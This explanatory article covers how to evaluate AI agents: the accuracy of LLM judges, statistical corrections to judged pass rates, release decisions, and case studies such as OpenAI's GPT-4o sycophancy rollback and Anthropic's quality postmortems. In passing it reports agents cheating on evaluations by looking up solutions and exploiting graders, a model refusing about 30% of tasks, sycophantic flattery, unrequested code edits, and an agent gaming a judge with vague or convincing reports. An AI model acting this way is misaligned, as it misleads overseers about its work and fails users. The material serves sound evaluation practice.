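Anthropic recommends using a separate judge for each quality and letting it answer "Unknown" when it has too little information. Dubois and colleagues ask the judge for an explanation before the verdict and a reference to the relevant part of the transcript, because judges sometimes report things that aren't there. They also found that a judge may start doing the agent's task instead of grading the agent's work, so the prompt has to mark clearly where the transcript begins and ends.

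These judges vary greatly in accuracy. Mohl and colleagues used GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to look for four kinds of flaw in benchmarks, then compared the results with 742 human checks. In this table, sensitivity is the share of flawed transcripts that the judge flagged, and specificity is the share of sound transcripts that it did not flag. The F1 score is high only if the judge flags most of the flawed transcripts and most of its flags are correct.

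| Flaw | Judge | Sensitivity | Specificity | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task can be passed by guessing | GPT-5.4 | 0.93 | 0.86 | 0.74 |
| | Sonnet 4.6 | 0.44 | 0.94 | 0.54 |
| Answer is available to the agent | GPT-5.4 | 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.50 |
| | Sonnet 4.6 | 0.42 | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| Answer format is unclear | GPT-5.4 | 0.25 | 0.97 | 0.30 |
| | Sonnet 4.6 | 0.45 | 0.89 | 0.37 |
| Tools are broken | GPT-5.4 | 0.74 | 0.89 | 0.27 |
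| | Sonnet 4.6 | 0.17 | 0.92 | 0.14 |

GPT-5.4's F1 score of 0.27 for detecting broken tools implies that only about one in six of its flags was correct. Because so few transcripts have this flaw, even an 11% false-alarm rate produces far more wrong flags than right ones. The judges also lacked context. CORE-Bench deliberately leaves out some Python packages because installing them is part of the task, and a judge that doesn't know this may mistake the missing packages for a broken environment.

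The true accuracy may be lower than the table shows, because the human graders could see the judges' output and may have been swayed towards agreeing with it. Dubois and colleagues recommend hiding that output from graders.

Their own refusal judge did much better, with an F1 score of 0.998. A refusal is usually visible in what the agent writes, but recognising a broken tool requires knowing how the benchmark is supposed to work. A judge's high score on one question is therefore not evidence that it will be reliable on another. The refusal labels came from a researcher on the project rather than independent graders.

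Cases the judge missed are the hardest part to measure. Suppose a judge flags 50 of 1,000 transcripts. People check 25 flagged transcripts and find the flaw in 20, then check 25 unflagged ones and find it in one. Each flagged transcript they read represents two, and each unflagged one represents 38, so an estimated 40 flagged and 38 unflagged transcripts have the flaw. The judge therefore caught only about 51% of the flawed transcripts, compared with 95% (20 of 21) in the uncorrected sample. Mohl and colleagues made this kind of correction. Because one missed case can change the estimate so much, they aimed for about 100 confirmed examples of each flaw. If 10% of transcripts have the flaw, finding that many by random sampling means reading about 1,000.

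### What large reviews have found

The best-known review of this kind comes from the Princeton leaderboard that first listed Claude Opus 4.5's score on CORE-Bench. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) covers 21,730 agent runs with nine models on nine benchmarks. The researchers used GPT-5 to judge 2,184 of the transcripts, from four of the benchmarks.

The official code for the customer-service benchmark τ-bench included an agent whose prompt contained worked examples. The review found that some of these examples came from the benchmark's own test tasks. Kapoor and colleagues had already spent $1,000 running this agent. They discarded its scores and based their analysis of failures on the other 1,634 transcripts.

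Those transcripts came from AssistantBench (web research), SciCode (scientific programming) and CORE-Bench. The table gives some of the results:

| Benchmark | What the judge flagged | Failed runs | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| AssistantBench | Broke an instruction | 67.0% | 44.7% |
| AssistantBench | Blocked by the environment | 56.4% | 2.3% |
| CORE-Bench | Broke an instruction | 62.8% | 28.1% |
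| CORE-Bench | Blocked by the environment | 40.3% | 10.6% |
| SciCode | Error in using a tool | 97.7% | 100% |

Every successful SciCode run also had tool errors, so a team that read only the failed runs might be too quick to blame those errors for the failures. The 56.4% for AssistantBench is also less informative than it looks, because the judge's instructions allowed that flag only when the agent gave no final answer, so it was bound to be rare among successes. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether an agent would have succeeded without the flagged problem.

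Reading the airline transcripts from τ-bench also revealed mistakes that a pass rate doesn't show. One agent charged $2,010 to the wrong payment method when the customer had a budget of $1,000. That run scores zero, the same as if the agent had declined to book anything.

People checked between 31 and 49 flagged runs for each of three questions, and found that 87%, 94% and 100% of the flags were correct. They did not check unflagged runs, so the real rates could be higher. None of the judge's six questions covered correct answers that the benchmark's grader had rejected. Such rejections later turned out to explain part of Opus 4.5's low score on CORE-Bench. According to Anthropic, the grader rejected "96.12" because it expected "96.124991…".

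The collection has since grown to 29,923 runs with 54 models and 13 harnesses, according to *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026). Many combinations of model and harness are missing, so a difference between two models' failure rates may come from their harnesses.

Government evaluators have adopted similar reviews. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, built a judge to search its old evaluation transcripts for cheating. CAISI found agents looking up solutions and exploiting graders, and its staff confirmed every successful case of cheating that CAISI reported. It warns that spot checks can miss rare behaviour and encourages other evaluators to describe how they reviewed transcripts when they publish scores. CAISI also contributed to the guide by Dubois and colleagues, as it explains in *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations*.

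The UK AI Security Institute's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* describes a review of 6,390 transcripts that found refusals and faulty tool use. Mohl and colleagues report that one model refused about 30% of its tasks by submitting the refusal as its answer. Under an ordinary pass rate, those runs would count as evidence that the model couldn't do the work.

Long transcripts are hard for people to check even when a judge has flagged something. *Transect* (2026) presents a tool that summarises what an agent did at each stage and links every part of the summary to the original record, so a reviewer can go straight to the relevant passage.

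### Correcting a judge's pass rate

Once a team knows how often its judge is wrong, it can correct the judge's scores. Suppose people have graded 200 runs chosen at random, and the judge has graded the same runs:

| | Judge passes | Judge fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People pass | 114 | 6 | 120 |
| People fail | 24 | 56 | 80 |
| Total | 138 | 62 | 200 |

The judge agrees with people on 170 runs, or 85%. But a judge that passed everything would agree on 60%, so some of that agreement means little. Cohen's kappa allows for this:

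κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement, 0.85, and p_e is the agreement expected if the judge had assigned its 138 passes at random. Both raters would pass a run with probability 0.60 × 0.69 and both would fail it with probability 0.40 × 0.31, so p_e is 0.538 and κ is 0.68. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

Kappa doesn't show which way the judge errs, so the team also needs the judge's sensitivity (se) and specificity (sp). If a pass counts as the positive result, se is 114/120, or 0.95, and sp is 56/80, or 0.70, which means the judge rejects only 5% of good work but accepts 30% of failures.

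Now the judge grades 1,000 further runs and passes 72% of them. Call this share q, and call the true pass rate p. The judge's passes consist of good runs that it accepts and bad runs that it wrongly accepts:

q = p × se + (1 − p) × (1 − sp)

Solving for p gives the misclassification correction:

p = (q + sp − 1) / (se + sp − 1) = (0.72 + 0.70 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.70 − 1) = 0.646

The corrected pass rate is about 65%.

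Prediction-powered inference is another way to combine a few human grades with many automatic ones. It takes the judge's average grade on the new runs and adds the average difference between the human and judge grades (human minus judge) on the 200 runs that both graded. People passed 60% of those runs and the judge passed 69%, a difference of −9 points. The judge passed 72% of the new runs, so the estimate is 72 − 9, or 63%.

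Its standard error has two sources. Write f for the judge's grade of a run and y for the human grade, each 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. With N = 1,000 runs that only the judge graded and n = 200 that both graded:

SE = √(var(f)/N + var(y − f)/n) = √(0.202/1,000 + 0.142/200) = 0.030

The standard error is 3.0 percentage points. The 200 human grades alone would give an estimate of 60% with a standard error of 3.5 points, so the extra 1,000 runs help only a little, about as much as 63 more human grades would.

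The gain is modest because the judge and the people disagree on 30 of the 200 runs, and measuring that disagreement more precisely requires more human grades. Even if the judge graded a million runs, the standard error would stay near 2.7 points. A more accurate judge that disagreed with the people on only ten runs, five in each direction, would reduce it to about 2.1 points.

The judge passed 69% of the original runs and 72% of the new ones, and the two methods adjust for this rise differently. Prediction-powered inference adds the 3 points to the human figure of 60%, which gives 63%. The misclassification correction adds 3/0.65, or 4.6 points, which gives about 65%. It divides by 0.65 because this judge's pass rate rises by only 0.65 points for each point of real improvement.

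The better method depends on where the new runs came from. If they came from the same agent and the same mix of tasks, prediction-powered inference is more precise, since the misclassification correction has a standard error of about 4.1 points. If they came from a new version of the agent, the 9-point difference may no longer apply, because it depends on the true success rate. The misclassification correction allows that rate to change, as long as the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same.

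### When the correction misleads

A new agent can easily change those error rates. Suppose a new version still succeeds in 60% of its runs but writes more convincing reports when it fails, so the judge accepts 50% of the failures instead of 30%. The judge's pass rate rises from 69% to 77%, a false gain of 8 points. Correcting both rates with the old specificity gives 60% and 72%, which increases the false gain to 12 points. Changing the judge has a similar effect, so Arize advises checking the judge against people again whenever its model or the mix of tasks changes.

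The human grades can be wrong too. Mohl and colleagues warn that people miss problems in long transcripts and that some verdicts depend on what the benchmark was meant to test. Both corrections estimate what the human graders would have decided, so they preserve any mistake those graders share, such as failing to notice that an agent invented a test result.

Judges can also favour some agents over others. Dubois and colleagues warn that they may give higher grades to longer answers, their own answers or those of similar models. Suppose two agents each succeed in 60% of runs, and the judge passes 95% of each agent's successes. If it also passes 30% of one agent's failures and 40% of the other's, because the second uses a model from the judge's own family, the agents' measured pass rates will be 69% and 73%. The team needs human grades for each agent to detect this bias. A second judge is a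 weaker check because two models can agree by making the same mistake. Kapoor and colleagues compared GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 as judges on one question and got a kappa of 0.82, but that agreement could include shared errors.

A rubric also becomes a target once a team starts improving the agent against it. An agent can avoid failing "misreports its own work" by writing reports so vague that they claim nothing. The judge would be applying the rubric correctly, but the user would be worse off. So someone has to keep reading transcripts without using the rubric. Husain and Shankar suggest reviewing at least 100 new transcripts after any major change, and 10 to 20 a week in between.

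That is enough to notice a new kind of failure but not to recalibrate the judge. The team would need about 100 newly graded failures to have about an 80% chance of detecting a drop in specificity from 0.70 to 0.50. If the agent fails 40% of the time, people would have to grade about 250 runs to get that many.

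## Deciding with scores and judgements together

A team about to release a new version of its agent may have a pass rate, counts from transcripts and the opinions of people who have used it. If these conflict, the team has to decide how much weight to give each. It is better to decide this before seeing the results, because people who already want to release will tend to trust whichever evidence supports releasing.

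### Which kind of evidence comes first

Researchers who evaluate schools and social programmes have long combined statistics with interviews and observation, an approach called mixed-methods research. Harvard Catalyst, a medical research centre at Harvard University, describes three basic designs. Researchers can start with qualitative work and use it to decide what to measure (exploratory sequential), start with numbers and use qualitative work to explain them (explanatory sequential), or collect both in parallel and compare them (convergent).

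Anthropic started with hands-on use when developing its coding agent, Claude Code. It says its developers first made quick changes in response to feedback from staff and customers. They later wrote evaluations for narrow qualities such as concision, and then for harder ones such as over-engineering, which means building more than the task needs. Tests made this way cover problems that users have had, but they miss any that the early users didn't run into.

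Some complaints are specific enough to suggest a test. In *Why does Opus 5 feel worse to work with?*, the blogger Mun logadan (2026) accepts that Claude Opus 5 is more capable than Opus 4.7 and 4.8 but finds the older models better to work with, because they ask when a request is unclear and don't change a plan without checking. This is one developer's opinion, but a team could write 50 vague requests and count how often each model asks a question before it starts work.

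Cursor assessed Claude Fable 5 in the other direction, starting with a score and then reading transcripts. The model set a record of 72.9% on an earlier version of Cursor's own benchmark, CursorBench. According to Anthropic's *Working at the frontier*, the score was so high that Cursor's team suspected cheating. They read the model's work on the hardest tasks and concluded that it was finding solutions no other model had found. The account is a customer story that promotes Anthropic's model, and it doesn't include the number of transcripts the team read. When Marius Buleandra of Anthropic read the transcripts behind a nine-point gain, much of the gain turned out to come from a defect in the evaluation.

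Starting with the score helps a team choose which transcripts to read. But the team may then investigate only surprising scores and miss a wrong score that matches its expectations.

In the parallel design, neither kind of evidence should influence the other before the comparison. Greene and McClintock (1985), in *Triangulation in Evaluation*, describe an evaluation that ran two methods simultaneously and independently. For an agent, this means not telling testers the pass rate until they have written down their opinions.

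Triangulation means checking a finding by measuring the same thing in different ways. *Toward a Conceptual Framework for Mixed-Method Evaluation Designs* (Greene, Caracelli and Graham, 1989) reviewed 57 evaluations and found that many of those claiming to triangulate had not used a suitable design. Few had combined qualitative and quantitative data in their analysis. Agent developers can easily choose an unsuitable design too, for example by using a high pass rate to refute a complaint about unrequested edits. The pass rate and the complaint concern different qualities, so the team has to check the complaint by looking for unrequested edits in some other way.

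### A release decision

Suppose a team runs two versions of a coding agent once each on 300 held-out tasks. The old version passes 186 (62%) and the new one passes 201 (67%). If we treat the runs as independent samples, the standard error of the difference is:

√(0.62 × 0.38/300 + 0.67 × 0.33/300) = 0.039

The gain of 5 points is therefore about 1.3 standard errors, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.6 to 12.6 points. Both versions did the same tasks, so the team can get a more precise answer by looking at the tasks where their results differed. If the new version passed 40 tasks that the old one failed, and failed 25 that the old one passed, the standard error falls to 2.7 points and the gain is 1.9 standard errors. The new version is probably better at passing the tests, and the team is inclined to release it.

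Meanwhile, eight people have spent a week using the new version for their own work. Several complain that it makes changes they didn't ask for. One asked it to correct a spelling mistake in a menu, and it also renamed a function. The team can't tell from these complaints how common the problem is. It also doesn't know whether the old version did the same, because nobody was looking for it.

So the team defines an unrequested edit as any change that the user did not ask for and that the requested change did not need. Renaming a function to tidy the code counts as one, but adding a test for the repair does not. The team draws 100 runs of each version at random from the benchmark, hides the version names and has two people grade every run. It leaves out the testers' own sessions, which prompted the complaint.

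The graders find unrequested edits in 5 of the old version's 100 runs and 18 of the new version's. The standard error of this difference is:

√(0.05 × 0.95/100 + 0.18 × 0.82/100) = 0.044

The 13-point increase is about 2.9 standard errors, with a confidence interval from 4 to 22 points. The evidence for the complaint is now stronger than the evidence for the higher pass rate, although it comes from a third as many runs. The tests missed the problem because a program still works after someone renames a function consistently.

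The team can also estimate how often each version passes without making an unrequested edit. If these edits are equally common in passing and failing runs, the rate is 0.62 × 0.95, or 59%, for the old version and 0.67 × 0.82, or 55%, for the new one. This drop is small and uncertain, but the new version no longer appears better, and it clearly makes more unrequested edits. The team reverses its decision and keeps the old version for now.

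The team then reads the 18 transcripts and finds that many of the edits follow from a recently added prompt instruction to leave code better than the agent found it. The team removes that instruction and repeats both measurements. If the pass rate stays near 67% and the edits fall back to about 5 in 100, the team can release the corrected version and add the edit count to its regression suite.

The team will need to define unrequested changes carefully once it starts optimising against the definition. FrontierCode 2.0, for example, rewards an agent for also repairing the same bug in similar code. A grader who counted every such repair as unrequested would push the agent towards doing too little.

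### What different decision rules hide

The example can come out differently under another rule, even with identical measurements. One option is a weighted total, such as the pass rate minus w times the rate of unrequested edits:

- Old version: 62 − 5w
- New version: 67 − 18w

The new version wins if w is below 5/13, or about 0.38. With a weight of 0.3, it scores 61.6 against 60.5, and the team releases it. With a weight of 0.5, it scores 58 against 59.5, and the team doesn't. The decision depends on how many unrequested edits one extra solved task is worth. That choice isn't visible in the total, and someone may have made it casually months earlier when picking the weight. A published weight does let people argue about it, and it means the team treats each release alike.

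Another option is to set a minimum standard for each measure. If the team requires a pass rate of at least 60% and unrequested edits in at most 10% of runs, the new version fails on unrequested edits, however many tasks it solves. This protects users from a serious fault that a high score elsewhere would otherwise outweigh. But thresholds don't detect changes within the acceptable range. A version whose edit rate rises from 5% to 9% still passes, and several releases in a row could each get slightly worse and still pass.

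Thresholds also reject good versions by chance. Suppose a team sets a minimum for each of five measures, and the agent's true performance is one standard error better than each minimum. The agent has an 84% chance of meeting any one minimum, but only a 42% chance of meeting all five if the errors are independent.

A team can also rank candidates by score and let a person veto the winner. This catches faults that nobody thought to measure, but the person may never try a better candidate with a lower score. For example, the best choice might be a version that passes 65% of tasks with almost no unrequested edits, but nobody will look at it if the reviewer accepts the top version, which passes 67%. Reviewing the top three would reduce this problem.

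A team can also combine these rules by setting minimum standards for faults that would be unacceptable at any pass rate, such as deleting a user's files, and weighing the other measures against each other.

### How Cursor, Anthropic and Descript combine evidence

Cursor compares its benchmark with what happens when customers use the product. In *How we compare model quality in Cursor*, Jain describes CursorBench as an offline evaluation built from Cursor engineers' real sessions, with deliberately short and vague requests. According to Anthropic's customer story, one task consists of an error report and the word "fix". Cursor also runs controlled experiments on live traffic. In one, it removed the agent's semantic search tool, which finds code by meaning rather than exact wording, and learned that the tool mattered most for answering questions about large codebases.

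In its live measurements, Cursor tracks several signs of how well the agent's work turned out and looks for them to move together, rather than optimising any one of them. This can reveal changes that score well offline but make the agent worse to use. Jain also reports that CursorBench's ranking of models is closer to the live results than the rankings from public benchmarks are. This check is valuable because a team that knows its offline score predicts real use can rely on that score for small decisions, without running a live experiment each time.

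However, Jain made that comparison in March 2026 with version 3 of the benchmark, and described the live measures only in general terms. The benchmark is now at version 4.1. Since version 3.0, Cursor has added tasks on planning, code review, following instructions and long projects, and has raised the time limit, so the agreement between benchmark scores and live measures may have changed.

Outsiders can't reproduce CursorBench scores. Digital Applied (2026), a consultancy's blog, points out that Cursor builds, runs and scores the benchmark itself and does not disclose the number of tasks. Epoch AI publishes CursorBench results but takes them from Cursor's leaderboard. Cursor also sells its own models. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that Cursor's Composer 2.5 scored 63.2% on version 3.1, a little below Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 at their highest reasoning settings and above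 both at their default settings. Although Cursor ranked its competitors first, customers still have to trust its figures.

Cursor publishes cost beside the score instead of combining them. These are some of the results for version 4.1 at the start of December 2026:

| Model and reasoning setting | Score | Average cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Neon (extra high) | 65.4% | $10.67 |
| Fable 5.2 (max) | 61.3% | $48.11 |
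| Opus 5.5 (max) | 58.1% | $11.88 |
| Gemini 4 Neon (medium) | 57.7% | $3.07 |
| Haiku 5.5 (max) | 48.4% | $1.14 |

A company with a few very hard problems and a company with thousands of routine ones could reasonably choose different rows. Cursor warns that small differences in score may be due to chance, and this probably applies to the 0.4-point gap between Opus 5.5 and the cheaper setting of Gemini 4 Neon.

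Anthropic's approach has more layers. One of them is A/B testing, in which a company gives different versions to different groups of users and compares the results. Anthropic recommends using each method at a different point:

| Method | When to use it | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Automated evaluations | On every change, before release | Give false confidence if the tasks differ from real use |
| Monitoring of the live product | After release | Problems reach users first |
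| A/B tests | For large changes, with enough users | Take days or weeks and reveal little about causes |
| User feedback | All the time | Few users report anything, and they rarely explain it |
| Reading transcripts | Every week | Takes a long time and covers few runs |
| Studies with trained raters | To calibrate LLM judges or grade subjective work | Expensive, and raters disagree |

Anthropic compares combining evaluation methods to the Swiss cheese model from safety engineering. Each method misses some faults, as a slice of cheese has holes, but the next method may catch them. If three methods each miss 20% of faults independently, only 0.8% get past all three. In practice, methods often miss the same faults for the same reason. For example, if staff tests and automated evaluations both use a build that customers don't have, neither will detect a fault that exists only in the customers'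 build.

Descript, which makes video-editing software, has a simpler system. It assesses whether its editing agent avoids breaking things, does what the user asked and does it well. People graded the results at first. LLM judges now do most of the grading with criteria from the product team, and people check the judges from time to time. Descript runs one set of tasks to measure quality and another to catch regressions. *Evals for subjective, stateful agents* (Zhu and Arasanipalai, 2026) adds that the company replays real users' projects whenever it considers a new model. Within six hours, it has results for quality, cost, speed and errors. It also uses signs of user dissatisfaction to help decide what to work on next.

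### A ChatGPT update that tested well

OpenAI had most of these layers in April 2025, when it released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days. The case involves a chatbot rather than an agent, but the company has described its decision in unusual detail.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial separately. One added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward during training. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the offline evaluations generally looked good and that the small group of users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody named sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users and agree with them. OpenAI had no evaluation for sycophancy in its release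 process, and it released the update because of the good test results, despite the testers' vague unease.

OpenAI finished the release on 25 April. Users found that the model flattered them, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on the evening of 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

The two favourable results were weaker evidence than they seemed. OpenAI's A/B tests use thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings among other measures, and OpenAI had just rewarded the model during training for earning such ratings. The test was therefore partly measuring what OpenAI had optimised, which is the situation Goodhart's law describes. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

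OpenAI then announced several changes to how it approves releases:

- Problems with hallucination, deception, reliability or personality can block a launch, as safety risks already could.
- OpenAI will block a launch because of qualitative evidence or indirect measurements, even if the A/B results look good.
- Tests for sycophancy become part of the release process.
- Some updates get an "alpha" phase, in which volunteers try them and give direct feedback.
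- Hands-on testing carries more weight in the final decision.

We can't tell from this episode how reliable the testers' unease was, because OpenAI does not report how often they had felt uneasy about an update that turned out to be fine. The episode is therefore weak support for trusting experts' instincts over data. It would have been better to ask the testers for examples and compare the old and new models on them. If those examples had suggested excessive agreement, OpenAI could have written 200 messages, each containing a bad plan or a false belief, and counted how often each model endorsed it. That would have turned the unease into a measurement before the launch, as happened in the example of the unrequested edits.

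### Faults that users noticed first

In August 2025, Claude's users began to report worse answers, and Anthropic at first couldn't distinguish these reports from the usual complaints. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* traces the worse answers to three overlapping infrastructure bugs. One bug sent some requests to servers set up for much longer conversations. It affected 0.8% of requests to the Sonnet 4 model at first, but after an apparently routine change to how Anthropic distributed traffic, it affected 16% in the worst hour. About 30% of Claude Code's users had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. Another bug occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers.

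Anthropic's evaluations missed these problems partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. An agent that writes a stray character into a program may get an error message, correct the line and pass the test, while the user sees it struggling. A fault in 0.8% of requests is also hard to detect in an average score, because even if every affected request had failed, a benchmark of single requests would have lost less than one point. Privacy rules slowed the investigation by limiting which conversations engineers could read.

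The bugs affected different users at different rates, so the reports seemed to contradict each other. Anthropic responded by building more sensitive evaluations, promising to run them continuously on the systems that serve customers, and developing better tools for tracing users' reports.

Something similar happened in the spring of 2026, this time because of changes to Claude Code itself. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three:

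| Change | Released | Reversed or fixed | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort | 4 March | 7 April | Faster replies, but users found the agent less intelligent |
| Deletion of old reasoning after an idle hour | 26 March | 10 April | A bug repeated the deletion on every turn, so the agent became forgetful |
| Limits on the length of replies | 16 April | 20 April | Worse code |

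Anthropic's tests of the first change had shown slightly lower intelligence and much shorter waits on most tasks. Anthropic thought this was a good tradeoff, but users disagreed. More testing of the same kind would not have prevented the mistake, because the disagreement was about how much weight to give speed.

The second change exposed a gap in the tests. It introduced a bug that got past code reviews, automated tests and the staff's own use of the product. The bug appeared only in sessions that had been idle for an hour, and an unrelated change to how Claude Code displays the model's reasoning hid it in most command-line sessions, so staff missed it even when they tested the public version. The third change had passed several weeks of internal testing. After complaints, Anthropic removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3%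 drop. At a pass rate around 60%, distinguishing a 3-point drop from chance takes about 2,100 independent trials of each version, so a small evaluation could easily have missed it.

InfoQ (2026) reports that one customer, Stella Laurenzo, measured the problem without Anthropic's help by analysing 6,852 Claude Code session files containing 234,760 tool calls. She found that the agent had shifted from reading code before changing it to editing first, and that its reasoning had become shallower. Anthropic's account doesn't confirm everything in her report, but the symptoms match. An audit like this can't show how many other users were affected, but it gives developers something far more specific to investigate than a remark that the agent feels worse.

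By then some customers had cancelled their subscriptions, and Fortune (2026) quotes users who felt the company had dismissed their complaints. Anthropic now plans to have more of its staff use the exact version customers have. It also promises to run a broad set of evaluations for every change to Claude Code's prompt and to release riskier changes gradually.

Users' complaints can also make a problem look larger than it is. In autumn 2025, more and more people reported that OpenAI's coding agent Codex was getting worse, although the company's staff and main product statistics gave no sign of it. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) describes how a team of engineers spent a week testing one possible cause after another. They moved all of OpenAI's staff to the customers' set-up, improved the feedback command so they could trace a bad session to the hardware it ran on, and sorted through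 more than 100 reports a day.

They found no single large fault that would explain a steady decline, but they did find that some older hardware performed slightly worse and that the agent became less accurate when it had to summarise a long conversation repeatedly. A bug that made it switch languages mid-answer affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions. Evaluations of recent prompt changes showed no harm. Users also complained of slowness, although average response times had improved. In a few of these sessions, the agent was retrying tasks with longer and longer time limits.

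The complaints were useful because they led to repairs, even though the most common explanation for them was probably wrong. If OpenAI had returned to an older version of Codex, it would have kept the old hardware and the language bug.

### Who can stop a release

Letting any tester block a release can catch problems that benchmark scores don't show, but it also lets people block one for bad reasons. A tester may be in a bad mood or dislike a change to a feature they built, and a junior engineer may find it hard to challenge a director who says the new version feels wrong. If nobody records the reason for an objection, the developers don't know what to fix, and the next version may meet the same objection.

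Giving more people an unrestricted veto also blocks more good versions. If five people can each block a release, and each independently objects to 10% of good versions, together they will block about 41% of good versions (1 − 0.9^5).

Even an informed feeling of unease will often be a false alarm. Suppose one release in ten has a serious fault, and testers feel uneasy about 60% of the faulty releases and 20% of the sound ones. Out of 100 releases, they will be uneasy about six faulty ones and 18 sound ones. A team that cancelled all 24 would discard three sound releases for each faulty one. But if the team can find out in two days whether a release has a serious fault, delaying 24 releases to catch the six faulty ones could be well worth it.

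This is why testers who object to a release should have to give a reason that the team can test, such as "it edits code I didn't ask it to touch, more often than the old version", rather than just "I don't like it". The tester supplies examples, and the team agrees on a definition of the problem and a number that would justify blocking the release. People who don't know which version they are grading then count the cases. In the worked example, the problem appeared in 18 runs of the new version and 5 of the old, so the team upheld the objection. If the count had been 6 against 5, the release could have gone ahead, no matter who had objected.

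The requirement would have been too strict for OpenAI's testers, who noticed something before they could name it. A team can let a vague objection delay a release for a day or two while testers compare the versions side by side and look for examples. OpenAI's new policy goes further and lets qualitative evidence block a launch without a precise count. That is sensible for severe faults. If a tester has a transcript of the agent deleting a customer's database, the team doesn't need to know whether this happens in 1% or 3% of runs before it stops the release.

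The team should also record each objection, the result of the test and what happened after the release. After 20 or 30 releases, it can see which kinds of objection tended to predict real problems. It may find that the director's objections were mostly about style, while a support worker who rarely objected was usually right.
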